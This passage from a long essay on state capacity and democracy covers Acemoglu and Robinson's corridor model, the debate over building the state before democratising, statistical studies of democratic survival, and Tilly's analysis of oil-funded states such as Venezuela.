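In the full model too, small differences at the start can lead to very different states, and the inclusive state ends up with the most capacity. Mann suspected that Nazi Germany mobilised its society less fully than Britain did, which would fit the result about capacity. Tilly's older claim that war made the state needs qualifying under this model, because a war that forces a government to build an army and a tax system could move a weak state into the corridor but could also push a balanced one out of it, into despotism.

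These results depend on how far ahead the players look. In the basic version, they care only about the present. When Acemoglu and Robinson let them consider the future, all three outcomes remain possible only if the players are impatient enough. If they are very patient, every starting point leads to an inclusive state. Acemoglu and Robinson justify assuming impatience by arguing that elite families die out or lose wars. That is plausible for early modern dynasties, but less so for a ruling party that plans decades ahead.

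### Switzerland and Prussia

Acemoglu and Robinson compare Switzerland with Prussia, whose ruling family came from Brandenburg. Brandenburg and the Swiss cantons both lay within the Holy Roman Empire and had inherited representative assemblies.

In 1291 men from three Swiss cantons swore to help each other and to accept no judge who had bought his office or came from outside. Their joint army defeated the Habsburgs, their nominal overlords, at Morgarten in 1315. The continuing Habsburg threat persuaded the independent-minded cantons to accept some central decision-making, but their local assemblies kept their power.

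Frederick William, who came to power in Brandenburg-Prussia in 1640, during the Thirty Years War, wanted a stronger army. In 1653 the Estates, the assembly that negotiated taxes with him, granted him 530,000 thalers over six years. He also won the right to collect the money himself, which let him start building a bureaucracy. In exchange, he exempted the nobility from tax. He soon began taxing without the Estates' agreement. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters, and the government had intimidated or arrested their leading activists.

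The paper describes the two countries' starting points around 1600 as fairly similar. This is debatable, because by then the Swiss had been independent in practice for a century. The difference the paper emphasises, a ruler's control over his territory, was already large.

Their evidence that the inclusive state became the stronger one is also thin. They estimate that taxes took about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland in 1860, against 5 per cent in Prussia. But recorded central taxes in Switzerland came to only 1.8 per cent. They had no cantonal figures for the period, so they inferred the rest partly from the ratio of local to central taxes in 1965. Tilly ranked the nineteenth-century Swiss central government far below Prussia's. The comparison is therefore better evidence that organised citizens kept the Swiss state accountable than that they made it stronger.

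### Who counts as society

Wang objects that the theory treats state and society as two separate rivals, each with a single will. In many countries the same people belong to both, as when landowners run local courts or merchants collect taxes for the crown. The economist Avinash Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, also asks for a closer look inside each category. Prussia's nobles, for example, sat in the Estates, which the model counts as society, but they also controlled local courts and accepted a tax exemption from the ruler who was dismantling the Estates' power.

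The book's treatment of India suggests a reply. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that caste divided Indian society so deeply that people could not organise to monitor the state. In their terms, a divided society has low capacity, and the Elector's bargain with the nobles lowered society's capacity further.

This reply deals with division, but it leaves unclear which side a noble judge is on. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a historian who knows that a state became despotic can always conclude that its society was badly organised. In 2019, when asked, Acemoglu doubted that his theories would help him forecast which African countries would do well. He thought that they could identify broad tendencies and lines of conflict, but that leadership and other details mattered too much for specific predictions.

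### Order first

Acemoglu and Robinson reject the idea that a country should build a strong state first and become democratic later. The classic source of this idea is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). Huntington thought that how much a government could govern mattered more than whether it was democratic. In this respect, he argued, the United States and the Soviet Union were more like each other than like the unstable states of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

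Huntington argued that disorder follows when political participation grows faster than institutions. Schools, cities and newspapers draw people into politics. If parties, courts and ministries are too weak to handle their demands, each group uses whatever means it has: students riot, workers strike and officers stage coups. He concluded that authority has to exist before anyone can limit it. He thought undemocratic institutions could supply this authority, and that communist parties were good at it.

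Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan made a narrower case in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* (1996). They held that modern democracy is a way of governing a state, so it cannot exist without one. Citizens need their rights protected and basic services provided, so the government must be able to tax, enforce the law and rely on a usable bureaucracy. People also have to agree on which territory and population the state includes. A majority vote cannot settle that question if people in a region deny that it belongs to the country.

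Linz and Stepan were interested in how a transition could strengthen the state, and did not conclude that an autocrat should rule until the state is ready. Spain held its first free national elections in 1977, before any regional ones, and so gained a parliament with the authority to negotiate autonomy for Catalonia and the Basque Country. In Yugoslavia, competitive elections took place only in the separate republics, where politicians had more to gain from nationalism.

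### Why waiting may mean waiting for good

By the late 1990s, new democracies had produced elected strongmen and ethnic wars, and the state-first view gained supporters. Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, uses the term "sequencing" for their advice that a country should put off democracy until it has the rule of law and a well-functioning state. He understood its appeal. In a passage that Wilson (2012) quotes, he described sequencing as putting unpredictable voters and new leaders inside "a sturdy cage built of laws and institutions".

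His main objection is that somebody has to build the institutions that constrain a ruler, and autocrats have little reason to do so. An independent court can rule against the president, and a merit-based ministry can refuse to hire the president's friends and gain authority that might rival the ruler's. The desire for economic growth gives autocrats little more reason to build them, since an economy can advance a long way without real progress towards the rule of law. Carothers (2009), in *Rule of Law Temptations*, adds that autocrats like law as an instrument of control, which is why many promise legal reform and then keep the judges obedient.

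As evidence, he cites Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where generations of authoritarian rulers promised to strengthen the state and left it weak. He accepts that a few autocrats kept such promises, mostly in a small group of unusual Asian countries. He also notes that rulers find sequencing convenient. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, and Chinese officials used it to present postponing democracy as the responsible way to achieve it.

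Carothers argues that impartial institutions do not threaten an elected government's hold on power in the way they threaten an autocrat's. Democracy also helps somewhat, because a change of government breaks up networks of influence inside ministries and a free press exposes officials who break the law. He accepts that elected governments can still find it hard to build good institutions. Their leaders may be corrupt or think only of the next election, and frightened voters may demand harsh policing at the expense of rights.

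Outsiders usually cannot choose the order of events either. When Indonesia's authoritarian government collapsed in the late 1990s, citizens demanded elections, whether or not the country was ready. Carothers also doubts that established democracies followed the recommended sequence. In the nineteenth-century United States, the rule of law and democracy developed together and unevenly, alongside slavery and frontier justice.

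He still thinks democracy needs a state. That state must have a monopoly of force and a minimum ability to function, but its institutions need not all be efficient and impartial. Where conditions are difficult, he recommends gradualism, which means introducing real political competition in small steps, such as local elections and legal space for independent newspapers and associations. He thinks poverty or ethnic division makes success less likely but not impossible.

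The weak point in his case is that, although many autocrats left weak states behind, elected governments in the same countries might not have built better ones. He also does not say exactly where a minimal state ends and a well-functioning one begins, although the dispute depends on this.

### The answer from Mansfield and Snyder

Carothers criticised the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, among others. In *Exchange* (2007), the two reply that countries taking their first steps from dictatorship towards elections are especially prone to civil and international war. Countries that already have a working bureaucracy and the beginnings of a sound legal system have often made the change peacefully. They conclude that reformers should build institutions before holding mass competitive elections whenever they can.

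In *Prone to Violence*, Mansfield and Snyder also warn of damage that outlasts the violence. If politicians compete for votes before there are courts or parties that reach across ethnic groups, they can win by appealing to one group against another. Once an ethnic nationalist movement takes hold among literate and politically active people, Mansfield and Snyder argue, it almost always becomes permanent. They suggest signs that a country is ready for open competition: growth outside the oil industry, limits on extreme corruption, and some legal remedy for people who suffer ethnic discrimination. By these criteria, they judged that Malaysia was probably ready to democratise further and that Pakistan and Iraq were not.

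Carothers replied in *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (2007) that Mansfield and Snyder had misdescribed his position, which was a defense of gradual reform. He also said they had avoided his central point, because they had not shown why an autocrat would build the institutions they wanted. This complaint is fair. They explain why early elections can be dangerous, but that danger gives a ruler no new reason to create independent courts.

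The two sides' practical advice differs less than their language suggests. Both favour preparation and want some order before national elections, but they disagree about how much political competition a country should allow while it builds institutions. Indonesia offers some support to each side. Communal violence killed thousands of people around the time of its transition, as Mansfield and Snyder would have feared. But the country went on to hold repeated competitive elections and transfer power peacefully, without first waiting for an autocrat to create impartial courts.

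### When the state grows and citizens' organisations do not

If a government hires more tax collectors, registers every resident and trains a better police force while unions, parties and associations stay as they were, the result Acemoglu and Robinson predict depends on where the country started. In nineteenth-century Montenegro, clans revolted against attempts to tax them and prevented a central state from forming. In such a place, a stronger state might bring the country into the corridor and prompt citizens to organise. Where state and society were already close in strength, the same growth in state power could produce despotism, under which citizens' organisations would decay and the state would eventually stop growing stronger.

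The authors also predict that despotism becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts, so they doubt that China will move smoothly to democracy as it grows richer. Continued growth in the Chinese state's capacity would not refute them, because a despotic state in their model can gain strength for some time before it levels off, and they give no date by which it should do so.

Carothers would expect the new capacity to be uneven, with coercive capacity outgrowing administrative capacity. The police would become more effective and the tax office would collect more, but judges would still be unable to rule against the government. If democracy came, it would be because citizens demanded it or the regime collapsed, not because the rulers had finished preparing for it.

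Mansfield and Snyder have more reason for optimism if the growth includes courts and a professional bureaucracy. These would make a later transition less violent, though their argument does not imply that the rulers will ever begin one. Huntington would welcome the added order for its own sake. The political scientist David Stasavage, whose history of democracy Wang also reviews, is more pessimistic about building the bureaucracy first. Rulers who can assess and tax their subjects through officials have little need to consult an assembly. Where assemblies came first, as in much of Europe, people were already used to acting together and could restrain the bureaucracy that followed.

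Tilly's prediction depends on how the government pays for its expansion. He would expect a high-capacity undemocratic regime if the money comes from oil, and the kind of bargaining that helps countries democratise if it comes from taxpayers (p. 173). Citizens can start this bargaining without strong national organisations, as the peasants of Renshou showed. Tilly therefore disagrees most clearly with Acemoglu and Robinson about a government that taxes its people heavily but bans their unions and parties. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect despotism to become entrenched there, while Tilly would think the rulers' need for money could still lead to democracy.

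## Does a capable state help democracy survive? The statistical evidence

Tilly, Carothers and the advocates of order first can each point to countries that support their side of the argument, so political scientists have compared democracies since the French Revolution to see whether those with capable states lasted longer. On the whole they did, but the advantage appears to come from impartial officials. Researchers have found no reliable sign of a similar benefit from control of territory or a large army.

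### Eight versions of the claim

Andersen and Doucette noticed that writers who say the state must come first mean different things by it, so they tested eight versions of the claim on data from 1789 to 2015. Each version defines state capacity as either control of territory or a good civil service. It concerns either the state a country has when it first becomes democratic or how the state changes afterwards. The claimed benefit is either that democracy survives or that it deepens, with fairer elections and freer parties and associations.

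The measures of the state come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks thousands of country experts to score political institutions. Territorial control is the share of a country's territory that the state effectively controls. Impartial administration, which is close to administrative capacity, is a score from 0 to 1 for how rigorously and even-handedly officials apply the law. A country counts as a democracy if it holds free and fair elections in which at least half of all men can vote, and its democracy breaks down in the year it stops meeting that test. The baseline models of breakdown cover 119 countries and 5,005 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

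The table gives the eight results from the models that include both measures of the state. An asterisk marks a statistically significant estimate, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5 per cent of the time. A negative number is good for democracy in the two breakdown columns, and a positive number is good in the two deepening columns.

| | Breakdown, by state at transition | Breakdown, by later change in state | Deepening, by state at transition | Deepening, by later change in state |
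|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial administration | −0.059* | −0.182* | 0.304* | 0.154* |
| Territorial control | −0.029 | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.119 |

The figure of −0.059 compares democracies that are alike in everything else the model includes. If one of them scored a full point higher for impartiality at its first transition, its yearly risk of breakdown would be 5.9 percentage points lower. Few pairs of countries are that far apart. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, was 0.177, so a country one standard deviation more impartial had a yearly risk about one percentage point lower (0.177 × 0.059 = 0.0104). The average yearly risk was 1.7 per cent.

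That difference adds up over time. If 100 democracies each faced a risk of 1.7 per cent a year, about 71 would survive for twenty years, compared with about 87 at a risk of 0.7 per cent. The reduction is an estimate, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

The estimate for territorial control is not statistically significant, but this does not show that territorial control has no effect. The margin of error runs from about −0.09 to 0.03, which includes both zero and the estimate for impartial administration. Territorial control at the transition also looked protective (−0.079) until Andersen and Doucette held constant each country's income and dependence on oil. A state that controls its territory may well make the country richer, so holding income constant would hide part of the effect of that control. Andersen and Doucette warn of this kind of error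 and left such variables out of their baseline for that reason. However, democracies that gained territorial control after their transition were not significantly safer in any version of the test. On balance, the evidence is good for impartial administration and weak for territorial control.

### Comparing a country with itself

Suppose mountainous countries tend to have both worse civil services and shorter-lived democracies. In a simple comparison across countries, the effect of the mountains would then look like an effect of the civil service. Researchers use fixed effects to deal with this problem. A country fixed effect removes the influence of everything about a country that never changes, because the model compares the country only with itself at other times. A year fixed effect removes the influence of whatever affected all countries at once, such as a world depression.

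Andersen and Doucette could use country fixed effects only for changes after the transition, because each country has just one score for the year it first became democratic, which leaves nothing to compare within the country. For tests of that initial score, they instead used fixed effects for world regions and controlled for colonial history. The figure of −0.059 therefore comes from comparing countries within the same world region, and lasting differences between those countries could still distort it.

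The estimate for later changes avoids that weakness, and it is larger. A country whose impartiality score had risen by 0.1 since its transition had a yearly risk of democratic breakdown about 1.8 percentage points lower. But this estimate is more open to reverse causation, in which efforts to end democracy reduce impartiality. A president who plans to stay in office permanently may first replace tax inspectors and election officials with loyalists, and rig the vote only some years later. Impartiality would fall before democracy broke down, so the fall would look like a cause of the breakdown even though both were parts of one plan. Andersen and Doucette used each country's score from the previous year, which does not help if the plan takes longer than a year.

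Scores from the time of the first transition are safer in this respect, because democracy could not have shaped the civil service before it existed. Andersen and Doucette conclude that these tests rule out reverse causation. A common cause is still possible. For example, a long tradition of independent courts might have given a country both honest officials and a durable democracy.

To get around such problems, researchers look for an instrument, something that affects the state and can affect democracy only through it. Andersen and Doucette used terrain type as an instrument for territorial control, and the rules for inheriting land before industrialisation as an instrument for impartial administration. The results were similar. The second instrument is open to doubt because inheritance rules also influence how much land a few families own, and large landowners have often fought democracy,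 as they did in Weimar Germany.

An expert who admires a country may give it high marks for everything. This could inflate the results on deepening, where both the state and democracy scores come from V-Dem. This bias matters less for the results on breakdown, because Andersen and Doucette took the breakdown dates from a separate dataset.

### Presidents and generals

In the 1960s and 1970s the typical threat to a democracy was a military coup. More recently, elected presidents and prime ministers have done most of the damage, usually in small and often legal steps. David Andersen, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Svend-Erik Skaaning asked in a 2025 article whether state capacity protects against both threats. *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (Kelemen and Knutsen 2026), a policy brief for the V-Dem Institute, summarises the article's results.

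The 2025 article adds three measures of administrative capacity to impartial administration: whether officials get their jobs on merit or through connections, how much bribery and embezzlement there is, and whether the state enforces clear laws predictably. For coercive capacity, it uses the number of soldiers per head as well as territorial control. Its data also begin in 1789.

| | Takeover by an elected incumbent | Coup or other overthrow from outside the government |
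|---|---|---|
| High administrative capacity | Lower risk | No clear protection |
| High coercive capacity | No clear protection | No clear protection |

The top row makes sense given what each kind of usurper needs. A president who wants to hold on to power needs tax inspectors to harass opposition donors, licensing officials to close newspapers, and clerks to strike opposition voters off the electoral roll. Officials appointed by examination have less reason to comply than officials appointed by the president. A colonel planning a coup needs only a few army units and the broadcasting station, so these officials cannot stop him by refusing to help.

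Andersen and Doucette also suggest that impartial officials protect democracy by making it less damaging to lose an election. If the health service and the schools treat everyone alike, a party can go into opposition without fearing that its voters will lose their benefits. Where each government hands jobs and services to its own side, both sides have much more to lose, and so more reason to cheat or to call in the army. If this second explanation is right, there should be fewer coups as well, but the 2025 results do not show that.

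The protection is incomplete. India's disciplined civil service did not stop Indira Gandhi from jailing her opponents in 1975. The result for incumbents may also partly reflect how state capacity is measured. Predictable enforcement of the law is a sign of a capable administration, but it is also among the first things to weaken when a president starts to put himself above the law. A study that uses it to predict takeovers is therefore partly using the early stages of a takeover to predict the later ones.

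The lack of a clear link between coercive capacity and coups is more surprising, because one might expect a strong army to help a government defeat rebels and plotters. The likely explanation is that the plotters are often in the army. The number of soldiers does not show whether an army obeys civilians or is what Tilly called an autonomous power centre.

Good administration also seems to help democracies survive economic crises. Andersen and Krishnarajan (2019), in *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown*, studied democracies between 1903 and 2010 and found that crises were less dangerous to those with better bureaucracies. Corrupt or partisan officials can waste relief money or steer it to the government's friends, which gives anti-democratic movements a grievance to exploit. Earlier research on crises had mostly assumed that officials simply turn politicians' orders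 into results.

### Capable autocracies

A police force that can find terrorists can also find dissidents. If state capacity helps both democracies and dictatorships last, building it under a dictator could postpone democracy.

In *The Effect of State Capacity on Democratic Transition*, Kuthy (2011) used a statistical model to estimate how state capacity changes the chance that a regime that has lasted so far will end. He found that higher capacity made authoritarian regimes more stable and transitions to democracy less likely, but also made new democracies more likely to survive. He argues that part of the mechanism is the same in both cases, since a state that delivers roads, schools and order wins at least acceptance from the public. This matters especially in a new democracy, where many people do not yet distinguish the government of the day from democracy itself and may blame democracy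 for bad services. Autocrats can also use political police, informers and torture, which democrats can't use systematically without ceasing to be democrats.

He compared South Korea with the Philippines. In South Korea, Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and built a highly capable state. Authoritarian rule lasted until 1987, and the democracy that followed has been stable. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972 and presided over a much weaker state. His regime collapsed in 1986. The state remained weak, and democracy survived there too, but with more difficulty. Two countries prove little, but they illustrate the trade-off, since South Koreans waited longer for democracy and got a more secure one.

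Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how likely autocracies are to become democratic, which studies of democratic survival don't measure because they exclude autocracies from their samples. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autocracy with a weak state has a 4 per cent chance of becoming democratic each year, and a democracy with a weak state has a 3 per cent chance of breaking down. In the long run, a country with a weak state would be democratic for 4/(4 + 3) of the time, or about 57 per cent. The table shows how this share changes if a stronger state alters both probabilities.

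| State | Yearly chance that an autocracy democratises | Yearly chance that a democracy breaks down | Share of time spent as a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4% | 3% | 57% |
| Strong, both chances halved | 2% | 1.5% | 57% |
| Strong, breakdown falls more | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| Strong, democratisation falls more | 0.5% | 1% | 33% |

State capacity makes democracy more common only if it reduces the risk of democratic breakdown by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of a transition to democracy. A finding that democracies with capable states last longer therefore does not by itself justify building a capable state before democratizing.

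It is also hard to measure how far state capacity stabilises an autocracy. In regimes that hold elections but tilt them in the ruler's favour, the ruling party and the state may be so entangled that a researcher cannot easily tell which of them keeps the ruler in power (Hanson 2018). A ruler might also use public services to win votes and the police to deter rivals, so each dimension of capacity needs its own indicator, and Hanson thinks good ones are sorely lacking.

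Evidence from older history is in line with Kuthy's results. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (2012) argues that, outside Europe, places with a long history of statehood tended to become less democratic, partly because established states limited European colonisation and the spread of European institutions and ideas that came with it. The colonisation explanation is specific to one period and implies little about a government that reforms its civil service today.

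### Growth and public services

Advocates of building the state first usually expect it to bring greater wealth and better public services as well as a stable democracy. The evidence on wealth and services conflicts.

In *One Road to Riches?*, Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues (2021) used data on about 180 countries between 1789 and 2019 to test the claim that countries grow more if they build a capable state before they democratise. They object that earlier writers compared prosperous European countries that built their states early with poor countries that democratised early, although the two groups differed in many other ways. A fairer comparison for a democracy with a weak state is how it would have fared if it had stayed autocratic. They therefore compared democracies with autocracies among weak states, matched otherwise similar countries, and sorted national histories into state-first,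 democracy-first and other sequences. They also examined Denmark, which built its state before it democratised, and Greece, which followed a different sequence.

They found little evidence that building the state first helped growth. If anything, democracy seemed to help, even in weak states. In *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, they suggest that voters can restrain a destructive ruler where no competent bureaucracy does, which would make democracy most useful where the state is weakest. They also share Carothers's doubt that autocrats will build good states and then give up power. These findings are compatible with Andersen and Doucette's, since a democracy can grow fast and still fall to a coup. In *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States*, Gjerløw, Knutsen and Wig (2022) acknowledge that we can't draw conclusions about democratic stability or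 civil war from their results.

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2015), in *State First, Then Democracy*, found the opposite pattern for the quality of government. They start from the problem of free-riding: most people want roads and schools, but each would prefer that others pay, so they need a state that can detect cheating. They argue that a state that already has this ability can keep it under democracy, but one that lacks it will struggle to acquire it once voters can refuse to let officials inspect their affairs. Greece, for instance, had no working property register in 2001. In a survey ten years before the financial crisis, more than a third of Greeks thought their compatriots were cheating on tax, the highest share in Europe.

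D'Arcy and Nistotskaya used land registers to measure how well a state could monitor people before it became democratic. A country received up to one point for each year it had a state-run register before democratisation, and mapped registers and wide coverage earned more of that point. Sweden had written registers from 1530 and began mapping farms and villages in 1628. By 1914, when it became democratic on the scale they used, it had 335 points, the highest score, tied with Finland. Greece had 37, and Benin, Mongolia and Senegal had none.

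Countries with higher scores have better governments today. Among 66 democracies, after allowing for economic development and for the level and length of democracy, a score one standard deviation higher went with 0.16 more points on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. It also went with less corruption, lower infant mortality and, in a group of 42 countries, about 11 more points in the international PISA school tests. The differences are modest but appear across many separate measures.

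A weakness of D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's study is that it included only countries that had been democratic for at least ten years before 2012. A country that built an excellent land register and remained a dictatorship is therefore missing from their data. They can show that early state-builders are better governed among countries that became stable democracies, but not that a country which builds its state first is likely to become one. They also compare countries at only one time, so whatever made Sweden keep good maps in 1628 may also explain why it is well governed now.

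### Whether democracy builds the state

Erik Wang and Yiqing Xu (2015), in *Awakening Leviathan*, found that countries gain some state capacity after they democratise. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's argument implies that they should gain little, because it holds that a state stays at the capacity it had when it became democratic. Wang and Xu followed 172 countries from 1960 to 2009, using an earlier version of Hanson and Sigman's index, which combines 24 indicators of administration, taxation and coercion.

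Capacity changes slowly, so most of a country's score this year comes from its scores in previous years. Wang and Xu therefore estimated two things: how much democracy adds in one year, and how much of any gain carries over. They found that democracy added 0.022 points after a year. The carry-over from the four previous years came to 0.894 in total. Since each year's gain is partly preserved and further gains come on top of it, the long-run effect is

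0.022 / (1 − 0.894) ≈ 0.21.

In the long run, democracy raised the capacity index by about a quarter of its standard deviation of 0.86. On these estimates, half of the gain would come within about seven years. With a full set of controls, the long-run effect falls to 0.135, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation.

Capable states might also be more likely to become democratic, which would again reverse cause and effect. Wang and Xu dealt with this by using waves of democratisation in the surrounding region as an instrument, assuming that when neighbours democratise, a country becomes more likely to do so for reasons unrelated to its own state. The estimated one-year effect rose to 0.105, almost five times the original figure. A jump of that size calls for some caution, because regional waves often have causes that also change states directly. The collapse of the Soviet bloc, for example,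 brought elections to much of eastern Europe but also transformed its ministries, armies and tax systems.

Wang and Xu think competition for office explains most of democracy's effect on state capacity. Politicians who expect to lose power have a reason to set up rules and neutral agencies that bind their successors, even though these also bind them. This argument is one answer to Carothers's question of who would build the institutions that restrain a ruler. When Wang and Xu tested competition and participation separately, greater competition was associated with higher capacity, while wider participation showed no clear effect. However, they could not cleanly separate the effect of competition from that of democracy as a whole.

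Democracy may not strengthen a state's administration at first. Bäck and Hadenius (2008), in *Democracy and State Capacity*, found a J-shaped relationship between democracy and administrative capacity. In the least democratic countries, a little more democracy went with a weaker administration. In the middle of the range it made no difference, and in highly democratic countries it went with a much stronger one. They argue that officials behave well when someone is watching them, whether a dictator from above or citizens, parties and the press from below. A regime that has begun to open up may lose supervision from above before it gains supervision from below, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev.

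This evidence therefore gives some support to Carothers's view that democracy and the state can develop together, and to Mansfield and Snyder's fear of the early stages of democratization. The effect Wang and Xu found is also small compared with the differences in state capacity between countries. By their estimates, a democracy that begins with a very weak state would still have a weak one decades later.

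### How Tilly's argument fares

The null results for territorial control do not refute Tilly, because territorial control is only one part of what he meant by state capacity. He judged capacity by what state agents can change in people's lives, and a government can control all its territory and still be unable to collect a tax, register a birth or enforce a contract. Andersen and Doucette chose the narrow measure so that they could separate it from the quality of officials.

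Tilly treated some capacity as a minimum requirement for democracy, whereas Andersen and Doucette estimated whether more capacity makes an existing democracy safer. Both could be right, because democracy may need a minimum of capacity even if capacity beyond that minimum does not help it survive. If countries without a functioning state never become democracies, they never enter the sample, and the estimates leave out the cases in which capacity matters most. The best test of Tilly's minimum would be to look for working democracies with almost no state, and his own search found mainly microstates and nineteenth-century Switzerland.

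The results count more heavily against his decision to put all capacity on one scale. In his terms, a government becomes more capable whether it doubles its army or stops selling jobs in the tax office. The evidence since 1789 suggests that only the second change is likely to make democracy safer, and mainly from its own leaders. Treating both as the same kind of change is a serious limitation in a theory meant to explain why regimes gain and lose democracy.

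Impartial administration is also hard to place in Tilly's scheme because it partly belongs to his definition of democracy, whereas Andersen and Doucette treat it as a feature of the state. Tilly's example of mutually binding consultation, a pension office that pays without a bribe, is very close to what V-Dem asks its experts to score. Andersen and Doucette avoid circularity by defining democracy through elections and political freedoms alone. Under Tilly's broader definition, their main finding means that countries whose officials already treated citizens equally were better at keeping free elections.

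His warning that a very strong state can overwhelm its citizens remains largely untested. Kuthy's finding that capacity helped autocrats stay in power supports part of it. But the models of democratic survival mostly assume that each extra unit of capacity has the same effect at every level, so they would not detect a point beyond which more capacity becomes dangerous. Their data also come from states that governed through clerks, soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly.

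## Does a state that does not need its citizens' money still answer to them?

Tilly expected a growing state to become more accountable if its rulers had to bargain with citizens for the taxes, soldiers and compliance they needed. Oil has given many governments a way to avoid that bargain, and several writers now expect advanced AI to do the same on a larger scale.

### Three ways to pay for a state

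Tilly distinguishes three ways states get the money, goods and labour they need (pp. 142–143). Rulers can run productive enterprises themselves, as kings did with royal estates and communist governments did with factories. They can control something valuable, such as oil, and sell it to buy whatever else they need. Or they can extract resources from the population through taxes, conscription and confiscation.

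A state needs much consent from its people only when it takes resources from them. A king with large estates needs stewards who do not steal too much, and an oil exporter needs to keep rivals away from the wells. A tax collector has to deal with thousands of people who would rather keep their money and who each get little in return for paying. Some hide what they own and others riot, so the government usually has to settle for less than it first demanded. It then comes to depend on the money, and the settlement becomes the starting point for its next demand. Tilly describes this as a hidden political cost of taxation.

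In a 2007 essay for The American Interest, Tilly argued that even brutal governments have to bargain a little with the people they tax, because rulers who crush a tax revolt must still make some sort of peace with the rebels and announce what they will expect in future. That is a very weak bargain, as Frederick William's treatment of the Prussian Estates showed. Tilly claims only that taxation opens a path to democracy over the long run. His example is the Stamp Act of 1765, through which Britain tried to make its American colonists pay more towards the costs of war and empire. The colonists resisted, and the dispute led to a war of independence.

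Taxation can also help bring an army under control. If soldiers' pay comes from taxes, the army depends on the civilian officials who collect and distribute the money, and indirectly on taxpayers (p. 173). Tilly draws on the sociologist Miguel Centeno, who compared Latin America with western Europe. The Latin American wars of independence were destructive but too small to force governments to mobilise whole societies, as the Thirty Years War had done in Europe. Latin American states therefore bargained less with their citizens, and ended up with weaker central institutions and more autonomous power centres.

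### Venezuela, 1900 to 2006

Tilly's fullest example of a state that avoided the bargain is Venezuela (pp. 165–173). It entered the twentieth century as a weak state that military strongmen had fought over for seventy years. General Juan Vicente Gómez took power in a coup in 1908 and kept it until he died in 1935. He built a national army, chose most of its officers from his own region in the Andes, and gave land to loyal followers. The country opened its oil fields in 1918 and soon became one of the world's largest producers. Oil gave Gómez an income that did not depend on popular consent, and he blocked every attempt to form a mass organisation.

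After Juan Vicente Gómez died, Venezuela's elite created an elected presidency with a single five-year term and banned left-wing activists as communists. The first president under this system, General Eleazar López Contreras, spent part of the oil money on welfare programmes to win popular support and shut out the left. Venezuelans received more from the state in these years but gained little more say in how it was run.

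All adults in Venezuela gained the vote in 1947, but a military junta seized power the following year. Tilly quotes the anthropologist Fernando Coronil, who argues that the oil boom meant the junta's leaders did not need to seek support from other groups. They built public works and sold oil concessions to foreign companies. Eventually they neglected even the armed forces, their original supporters. In 1958 discontented officers overthrew them with considerable popular support, and an elected civilian, Rómulo Betancourt, became president.

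For the next forty years two parties alternated in power. When oil prices soared in 1973, President Carlos Andrés Pérez expanded public works, nationalised the oil industry and borrowed abroad against future oil income. The debts remained after the boom ended. Pérez returned to office in 1989 after campaigning on public works and price controls, then announced spending cuts and higher charges for public services. Fights between commuters and drivers over fares in Caracas turned into looting. The army moved in, and about 300 people died. Similar violence broke out in sixteen cities within two weeks.

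Hugo Chávez, a paratroop officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency by a large majority in 1998. He presided over a new constitution that strengthened his office, and the congress and supreme court were gone by the end of 1999. He also took more of the state oil company's revenue. Over the next seven years he survived a coup, a general strike and a recall vote, while his allies packed the new supreme court and prosecuted opponents. Chávez had many supporters among the poor, and his admirers considered his government more democratic because it reached people whom earlier governments had ignored. Tilly disagreed because protection and binding consultation had declined. He estimated that Venezuela in 2006 had the most capable state in its history and was becoming less democratic.

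Venezuela's story supports Tilly's account of how rulers used oil, but it is weaker evidence that oil prevented democracy. The country was undemocratic for decades before anyone drilled there. Freedom House gave it the best possible score for political rights from 1976 to 1986, a period that began just after Pérez put the oil under state control. Tilly calls that score optimistic and considers the country barely democratic, although he relies on the same scores elsewhere. In the 1960s and 1970s, elites abandoned democracy in Brazil, Uruguay, Chile and Argentina, while Venezuela kept its elected civilian governments. Oil money may have helped by giving both parties something to share.

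The events of 1989 also fit poorly with Tilly's argument. He predicted that a fall in the oil price would force rulers such as Chávez either to cut spending or to turn to their own citizens for money, and that either choice would open negotiations that could lead towards democracy. Pérez had already faced a similar situation. He cut spending and asked citizens to pay more, and the results were a massacre, two attempted coups and the election of Chávez. Tilly did warn that a new strongman might topple the old one. But a government that has lived on oil for seventy years may have no parties, unions or tax offices through which to bargain with citizens when it needs their money.

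### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

The political scientist Michael Ross has argued since 2001 that oil helps autocrats survive by letting them keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage. Researchers call such governments rentier states because they are funded by rents (income from owning a scarce resource) instead of taxes on their people's work. The resource curse is the harm that resources can do to a country's politics or economy. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross traces the term to a work published in 1993.

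Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They suspected that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for the effect of oil, so they gathered data back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight fit the pattern that the resource curse predicts. In 19 others, democracy and resource wealth tended to rise together, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical models, which used country and year fixed effects, gave similar results.

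Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before about 1980 and wrong about the period since. Most of the years in the data provide little evidence about oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

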